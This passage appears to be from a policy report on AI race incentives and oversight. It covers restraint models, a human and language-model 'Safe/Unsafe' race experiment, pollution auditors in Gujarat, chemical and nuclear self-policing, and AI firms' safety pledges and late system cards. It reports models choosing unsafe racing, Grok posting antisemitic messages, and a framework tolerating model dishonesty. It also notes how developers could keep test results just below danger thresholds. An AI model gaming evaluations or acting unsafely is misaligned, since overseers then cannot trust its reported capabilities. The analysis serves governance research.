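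The longest lag that mutual restraint can survive depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. With the profit and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, their formula implies that raising the risk of disaster per unit of time from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable lag about seven times as long. This calculation assumes that the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed.

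Even a very short lag does not guarantee restraint, because both firms racing is provably an equilibrium at every lag. As in a stag hunt, each firm must also trust its rival to hold back.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, shows that faster news of a rival's stop can at first make restraint harder. Each firm thinks its rival is either a calculating company or one that will never stop. In one example, the rival has only about a one-in-twelve chance of being calculating, yet the firms can still stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive. With faster news they can no longer do so, and restraint becomes possible again only when the average delay drops below about 0.56 units, because a firm that stops first can then count on a calculating rival to follow quickly. A monitoring scheme that cuts the delay from three units to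 one would therefore do harm in this example. The model also shows that restraint requires a minimum of trust, however fast the news travels.

### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put human players into such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 were included in the main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

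In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

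The payoffs imply the following expected earnings, set here beside what participants did from the second round onwards.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's earnings if both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each player's earnings if both always choose Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Earnings from always choosing Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
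| Share of choices that were Unsafe | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

At the highest risk, two players who raced throughout could expect barely a ninth of what two safe players earned, yet more than half of all choices were Unsafe. The rules help explain this, because a single Unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. In a nine-round race at the 90 percent level, that one round raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Players are therefore always tempted to edge ahead and afraid that the other will do it first.

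Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and people who took bigger gambles in a separate task did not play Unsafe more often. The 10 percent group, added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the 60 and 90 percent groups.

The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analysis done after these predictions had failed. The clearest is that players responded to their rival's previous choice. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in that round. An alternative analysis, which gives each pair its own general level of risk-taking, reduces the figure to about 1.3, just short of statistical significance. Part of what looks like retaliation may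 therefore come from pairs in which both players were already inclined to take risks.

The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

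This game had no evaluator, so it tests only race pressure. It is still informative about transparency, because each player saw the rival's latest choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round. Every Unsafe choice was detected immediately, but only the rival could respond, mainly by playing Unsafe too. Full information did not produce restraint under those conditions. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding monitoring, binding commitments and liability in later experiments, which would test outside checks more directly.

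The experiment also tests the evolutionary simulations. Its designers built a simulation with four rules: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that, at its main setting, it predicts 99, 98 and 2 percent Unsafe play at the three levels of risk. People's choices varied much less. To fit the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying very weak, with a β of only 0.01. At that value, a player who meets somebody earning 50 points more copies them 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The thresholds in the simulations of media and regulators may likewise be less sharp among real users and companies.

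### Language models in the race

Pham and colleagues also had each of several language models play the same two-player game against itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 56 percent. Three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

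Similar averages can hide very different behaviour. When the researchers sorted all the races by their sequence of moves, they found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. That model chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, so it played much more like a calculating player than like the human participants. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it hardly mattered for GPT-5-nano.

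It is also unclear how well such models follow the game. The researchers tested this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven in the comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time.

These results, like those from the human experiment, concern race pressure and not outside evaluators. They also cast doubt on testing designs for audits and penalties on thousands of simulated companies run by language models. Pham and colleagues found that changing one instruction, the description of the company executive's willingness to take risks, from the most cautious version to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played. An experimenter who added an auditor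 to such a simulation could easily mistake the effect of the prompt's wording for the effect of the auditor.

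## Paid auditors and self-policing in other industries

Three cases provide evidence on whether outside checks change what real companies do. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists ran a randomised trial of the auditors who measure factory pollution. American chemical companies adopted a shared safety code that no outsider checked, and American nuclear operators set up a body that inspects all of them but shows its grades to very few people. The Gujarat trial is the only experiment, so it provides the strongest evidence about cause and effect. The chemical and nuclear cases are closer to the situation of AI developers, because those companies policed themselves to protect a shared reputation.

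### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to send the state regulator an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the factory and the regulator. The written safeguards looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

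Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the audit market had largely stopped producing real audits. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories paid about 24,000 on average, and a report could cost as little as 10,000, or roughly $200. At such prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. Factories wanted favourable reports, so a reputation for leniency brought auditors business.

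The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 of them kept the usual system while a randomly chosen 233 had a reformed one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
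- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the usual system, where the auditors did not expect these checks. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

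| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. These figures also give a rough value for q, the detection probability. Under the usual system, 44 percent of readings broke the limit, but auditors reported only about 16 percent as violations. Even if all those reports were correct, auditors disclosed only a little over a third of the violations. The same calculation for the reformed system gives a ceiling of about 86 percent. In practice, q was even lower under the usual system because the regulator distrusted the audits and hardly used them.

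False readings for airborne particles clustered just below the limit. Auditors under the usual system placed 73 percent of factories in a narrow band there, but the back-checks found only 19 percent in that band. A reading in that band meets the limit without looking suspiciously good.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at factories under the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors. Comparing these firms' readings directly with back-checks gave an estimate in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

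Factories in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The size of the effect also depends on a few factories in the comparison group with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimated effect and leaves it on the edge of statistical significance, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

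Honest audits raised every factory's chance of being caught, but only the worst polluters cleaned up. The regulator's records suggest this was because only they had much to fear from being caught. When inspectors found a factory less than 1.5 times over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 percent of cases. For factories more than ten times over, it did so in more than 70 percent.

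The trial had too few factories to test each of the four changes separately, so its results do not show how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory, and how much from the higher fee, the back-checks or the accuracy pay. Accuracy pay may have contributed, since reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But the bonuses began for the whole group at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

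For the other parts, Duflo and colleagues rely on economic reasoning. An auditor whom nobody checks can pocket a higher fee. Back-checks alone leave factories free to hire lenient auditors, and random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring. Their reasoning is plausible, but a government that copies only one of the four changes cannot cite the trial as proof that it will work.

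Other evidence also suggests that who pays an auditor matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Yet in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Their own alternative ran for only two years, and they warn that the colleges doing the back-checks might eventually have colluded with auditors too.

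### Chemical companies without outside checks

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry was already falling, and it dropped from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. According to industry polls, people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones. Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and notes that they arose only in industries that the public or government saw as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

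The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the chemical industry's output, adopted a code called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to join. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Its pollution section required companies to keep reducing waste without saying by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify it. During the 1990s, the association expelled no members for falling short.

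In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless became cleaner. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using a federal database in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

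Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox offer an explanation for both findings. If outsiders cannot tell which members follow the code, a poor performer can use membership to avoid criticism, and then has less reason to improve.

The evidence that membership did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, but so few companies changed their membership during the period that this comparison could have missed a real effect. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more fully. The programme may even have helped clean up companies that never joined. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions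 fell by nearly half over the decade, and after 1990 improvement sped up among non-members but not among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention to the companies outside it, which would make a comparison between members and non-members understate its benefits.

Still, the association held thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could press the laggards, and its members did no better than companies outside it. This counts against a more favourable account in a 2011 report on how dangerous industries can police themselves, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. The report cites research attributing the programme's success less to formal sanctions than to peer pressure and shared norms.

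The industry later added outside checks. In 2002 its representative told a student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle, that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and a compulsory security programme "with third-party verification" (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Lenox told the newspaper that the industry was getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Basta, writing in the trade press, found the compulsory auditing remarkable for a programme that had perhaps begun as a way to head off regulation.

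The effect of certification is harder to judge because King and Lenox's data end in 1996, before it began. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King concludes that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. He adds that a federal report credited the 2000 study with helping Responsible Care to fulfil its promise. That is evidence that the study influenced the programme's rules, but it does not show how much cleaner certified plants became.

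The case also shows why a shared reputation is not enough to make companies behave. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free riding on other companies' efforts and the tendency of poor performers to join as two of the main obstacles to self-regulation. A trade association can also improve the industry's image without changing its conduct, which is cheaper.

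### Nuclear operators as each other's hostages

In 1979 part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, a book based on more than 100 interviews, argues that the accident had made each company a hostage of the rest, because another disaster at the worst-run plant could end the whole industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, gives the same motive in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Devanney, who favours INPO's approach, points out that the plants were also tied financially, because under federal nuclear liability law they in effect insured one another.

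INPO does much more than the chemical association did. According to the oil spill commission, about 20 inspectors visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, and a full inspection took five or six weeks. Some of the inspectors were on loan from other operators, which spread good practice and gave the teams recent experience. INPO also matched industry salaries, so it avoided the shortage of experts common among government inspectors. In 2010 it had about 400 staff and a $99 million budget, all paid for by the industry.

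INPO grades each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the chief executives (26 at the time of the commission's report) in a private room and reads out every site's grade. An executive whose plant has received a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO announces only the plants that earned a 1, and it never makes the other grades public.

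Two outside bodies learn about poor performance. The industry's mutual insurer may look at the grades, and it charges well-rated plants less. It would also quickly consider withdrawing cover from a company that left INPO. The NRC, which can shut a plant down, meets INPO four times a year and hears from it about serious problems at particular plants. Ellis, INPO's head at the time, listed confidentiality as a source of accountability, along with grades, industry pressure and insurance rates. Operators probably speak more freely when their answers will stay private, but confidentiality also makes the system depend on the few people who see the results.

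Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that belonged to the Philadelphia Electric Company, is INPO's best-known success, but it also shows how much can go wrong with such an arrangement. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a letter to the company's board in January 1988. The company's president forwarded it to the NRC with a covering letter (Austin 1988). INPO found declining standards in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant a 5 and got what Pate called a defensive response. In November 1986 it raised the grade to 4.

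On 24 March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been seen asleep in the control room, and a week later it ordered the plant to close, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The sleeping had gone on for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, so it was already happening when INPO raised the grade. Witnesses later told company investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and about one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

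The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's letter gives a different account. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional. Working inside the control room, the engineers saw the worst conduct, complained to managers without result, and then reported it to the NRC, which used its legal powers to stop it. INPO had correctly diagnosed a badly run plant more than two years earlier. But its inspections had not exposed the sleeping, and its grade of 5, which the commission describes as triggering a shutdown, had not closed the plant.

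INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. It told the board that the company's recovery plan would not last, and gave the plant another rating of 5 in September 1987. Even then, the company at first refused to show INPO its internal investigation. In his letter, Pate held senior management responsible and asked the company to send copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The company's president resigned on 3 February 1988, after INPO's criticisms had become public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The NRC later proposed a $1.25 million fine and penalised 33 operators individually, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The commission says the industry took INPO seriously after this case. Wallace (2011) recalls that some members had challenged its authority during its first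 five years.

American plants have become much safer and more reliable since the 1980s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is uncertain how much of this is due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC was also inspecting the same plants, and operators had commercial reasons to improve. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive who puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. It also cites 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns, but a model cannot fully replace the missing comparison. INPO's grades are confidential, which makes independent study harder. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, has faulted INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and has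 asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

INPO's influence over the industry also depends on which companies join it. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others said they might join later, and most new reactor companies have yet to build anything. But a newcomer that stays out could still cause an accident that ruins the rest of the industry. The NRC also planned to reduce its inspections, partly because it considered the industry's safety culture so strong. If that culture depends on having a strict regulator behind INPO, fewer inspections could weaken it.

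### How far the conditions hold for AI

The Gujarat results suggest that an auditor's income should not depend on pleasing the company it audits. AI developers could meet this condition by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the auditor. Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, whereas few organisations can competently examine a frontier developer, and each would need time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases like this. Under the 2026 plan, AI developers would hire their own auditors, overseen by a finance-style standards body, so the reliability of the audits would depend heavily on how well that body checked the auditors' work.

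Checking the auditors requires a second measurement to show whether the first was right. For some tests of AI models, a second team can repeat the test on a saved copy of the model, which, unlike smoke from a chimney, stays the same between visits. Two honest teams may still get different results if one is better at eliciting the model's capabilities, so an accuracy bonus would need to allow for skill as well as honesty. Back-checks are much less useful for auditing a company's conduct, because a second auditor has no measurement to repeat. At Peach Bottom, the evidence of misconduct came from engineers working on the shifts.

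Auditors also need something definite to check. Responsible Care asked for continual improvement without saying how much, so almost any company could claim success. But exact limits can encourage false reporting, as with the invented readings clustered just below Gujarat's limit. An AI developer with a fixed danger threshold would have a similar reason to prefer tests whose results fall slightly below it. INPO tries to avoid this problem by having experienced inspectors judge how a plant is run instead of completing a checklist. This requires inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect.

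Somebody must also be able to act on a bad result. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's power, and the NRC could close a reactor. For AI, the equivalent would be an authority that can stop a release or restrict a model's use, or an insurer whose cover a developer needs. Insurers that exclude AI-related harm cannot yet fill this role. Voluntary oversight has a poor record when it replaces regulation. The oil spill commission recalls that in 2004 the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

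The hostage argument is an example of the shared downside that Askell and colleagues describe, and it applies only partly to AI. After one developer's accident, a rival that looked safer might gain its customers. The nuclear operators also faced much less competition, as King and Lenox note, so they lost little by helping a badly run plant. An AI developer that helped a competitor fix its safety problems might fall behind. It is also unclear whether developers would accept strict inspection before an accident, since the nuclear industry accepted it only after one.

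A private meeting like INPO's would be easy to arrange for AI because there are far fewer chief executives. The inspections behind the grades would be harder to arrange. When the commission considered a similar body for offshore oil, it heard that companies might refuse to let competitors see their technology, and that cooperation on safety could lead to accusations of breaking antitrust law. Both problems apply at least as strongly to AI, where an inspector on loan from one developer could bring back a rival's methods. An AI inspectorate would therefore probably need its own permanent staff, with salaries comparable to the developers' own.

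It would also need to be separate from the industry's lobbyists. The commission found that the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for oil companies and also lobbied for them, had increasingly produced standards that almost any operator could already meet. A group that lobbies for AI developers would be similarly tempted to set easy standards if it also wrote the rules for auditing them.

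## The safety pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House they would test their models and report the results. Sixteen companies made similar promises to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024. Neither agreement created a body to check whether the companies kept their word, so journalists, researchers and campaigners did most of the checking. The two sets of pledges are as close as anything in AI to a test of whether reputation alone can make companies keep their promises.

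### What the companies promised

The first White House signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The fact sheet, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight promises. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to report publicly what the systems could and could not do. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

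A longer version of the text limited these promises, where they mentioned particular models, to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", according to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. That includes nearly every major model since July 2023 if "current" refers to that date. But if the frontier moves as better models appear, the limit excludes a company's new model whenever it is slightly weaker than a rival's best.

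Nine of the White House companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, along with seven newcomers such as xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set danger levels. The companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below those levels.

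The Seoul clauses on outside testing are weaker. The companies affirmed external testing as good practice, but they promised only to consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate" and to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risk, "if at all". A company could satisfy the second clause by announcing that no outsider had taken part. Each company also chose its own danger levels and could revise its framework if it publicly explained the change. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text said how soon after a release the safety report had to appear, which mattered a great deal in 2025. There was already some reason for doubt at the time of the Seoul summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that three of four leading developers had not yet given Britain's safety institute the early access they had promised at Bletchley in 2023.

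The promise to publish a framework required only a document, and anyone can see whether a company has kept it. The March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, came out a month after the deadline and listed twelve companies that had published a framework. Twenty companies had signed by then, so eight had not kept the promise.

Companies can also change these documents. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). In game-theoretic terms, OpenAI announced that it might respond to a rival's defection by defecting too. Some governance experts praised the company for saying so openly, and others were alarmed.

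### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) conducted the most thorough check on the first round of pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. For example, the promise to report publicly became seven indicators, and the promise to help outsiders report flaws became two. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, largely because the promises were vague, and the whole team settled these disagreements.

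A company earned a point only if its own published material showed that it had kept that part of the promise by the end of 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

Companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between promises.

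| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models internally and externally | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Help outsiders find and report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

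Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated content, but only eight make models that produce audio or images. The top score is therefore high mostly because companies with nothing to mark passed by default. There are two figures for model weights because the paper's text gives the software company Palantir 0 for security, while its detailed table gives it full credit.

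The individual indicators are more informative about outside checks. Half the companies showed that they had brought in outsiders to try to make their models misbehave. Five had published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. However, all sixteen had reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models.

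Scoring only public evidence biases these results in both directions. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose this scores zero, and only the reporting promise required companies to publish anything. The security scores therefore probably understate how well companies protect their models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also could not verify companies' claims about themselves. A high score therefore shows that a company documents its good conduct well, which is easier for a large company with policy staff.

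For a 2024 article in MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories directly what they had done, and six replied. Their answers similarly showed more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information or public reporting.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and presented it as the best model available on common benchmarks. It published no system card, the report on tests and safeguards that developers normally release with a model. Google had pledged at the White House and in Seoul to publish safety reports, and both pledges almost certainly covered this model.

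Journalists noticed the missing safety report within days. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or American safety institute had tested it. The next day Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". But as TIME later pointed out, Google had already made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

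Google published a short system card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it replaced the card with a 17-page version that described specific dangerous-capability tests and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

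The missing information was important. The May update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached an internal alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google sets such thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, which the model did not reach, but it still planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards in response. Nothing Google published at launch disclosed this.

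Google still had not said who the outside testers were. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, calls this an explicit violation of the Seoul clause on explaining how outsiders are involved in its timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. The group called a protest for 30 June, and on 29 August it published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians accusing Google of a breach of trust. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several private testers, including Apollo Research. UK AISI had received it only after the public release.

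The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they did their work. Each request would close a gap in the Seoul text that Google had been able to use. Google replied that it was already meeting its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google DeepMind later published the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a separate document on dangerous-capability tests for its next flagship model.

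### OpenAI's missing card for GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, also without a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) says that reporters had asked why by the next day, and a spokesperson replied that there would be no separate card because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". Unlike Google, which had said its report was coming, OpenAI held that it had no obligation to publish one.

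OpenAI had a reasonable case under the Seoul commitments, which cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. In a comparison in Google's system card, GPT-4.1 scored 66 percent on a set of difficult science questions, against 84 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent for OpenAI's own o3, which was released two days after GPT-4.1 with a safety report. The case is weaker under the White House pledge if its "current industry frontier" means the frontier of July 2023, because GPT-4.1 was clearly more capable than the models of that time.

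The defence also overlooks the report's purpose, which is to show outsiders how dangerous a model is. A model can be dangerous even when a better one exists. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than its earlier GPT-4o, and safety tests had found that GPT-4o posed some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would withhold a model. Kahn and Nolan noted that without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. Neither pledge gave anyone else the authority to decide what counted as a frontier model, so OpenAI decided for itself.

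A month after launching GPT-4.1, OpenAI opened a website with safety results for several of its models, including that one. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quotes OpenAI as saying that these were only a subset of its results. Some were unflattering. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23, worse than o3, on an academic test of resistance to prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, though it scored 0.96 on such prompts written by people. OpenAI thus published some of what a system card would have contained, while maintaining that GPT-4.1 did not require one.

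### xAI's Grok 4

Elon Musk's xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version of Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The launch presentation did not mention the episode, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). A week later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had not published a system card for the model.

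Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote that Google and OpenAI had their own failings but at least tested their models before release and documented the findings, while xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Futurism, which reported the exchange, observed that outsiders could not tell who was right.

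xAI's defence came from an adviser's social media post, and its documentation came six weeks after the launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. TIME still reported on 29 August that xAI had released no safety report, so either the company posted the card later than its date suggests or reporters writing about that very subject missed it.

The card rested on a safety framework with very lenient limits. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that xAI considered a model acceptable if it was dishonest less than half the time on one honesty test, whatever else the model could do. The company also set a limit on how often a model may answer forbidden questions, but did not say whether Grok 4 had met it. The Seoul text required danger levels but did not specify how strict they had to be, so xAI could comply on paper with levels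 that barely restricted it.

xAI's later record is uneven. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) covers chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and manipulation. But in July 2026 the company, by then part of SpaceX, launched Grok 4.5 without a card, according to Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026). If that trade-press report is right, the criticism of 2025 did not lead xAI to publish system cards consistently.

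### Whether publicity worked

Outsiders detected all three lapses almost at once. The detection probability q is close to 1 for a missing document, because anyone can see that it is missing, but far lower for a missing or careless test, as the argument between Marks and Hendrycks showed. A company under pressure therefore has a reason to publish a report with little detail, since a six-page card ends the headlines about a missing report and few readers can judge the tests behind it. Meta's system card for Llama 4, published the same spring, was about as brief as Google's first one and drew similar complaints.

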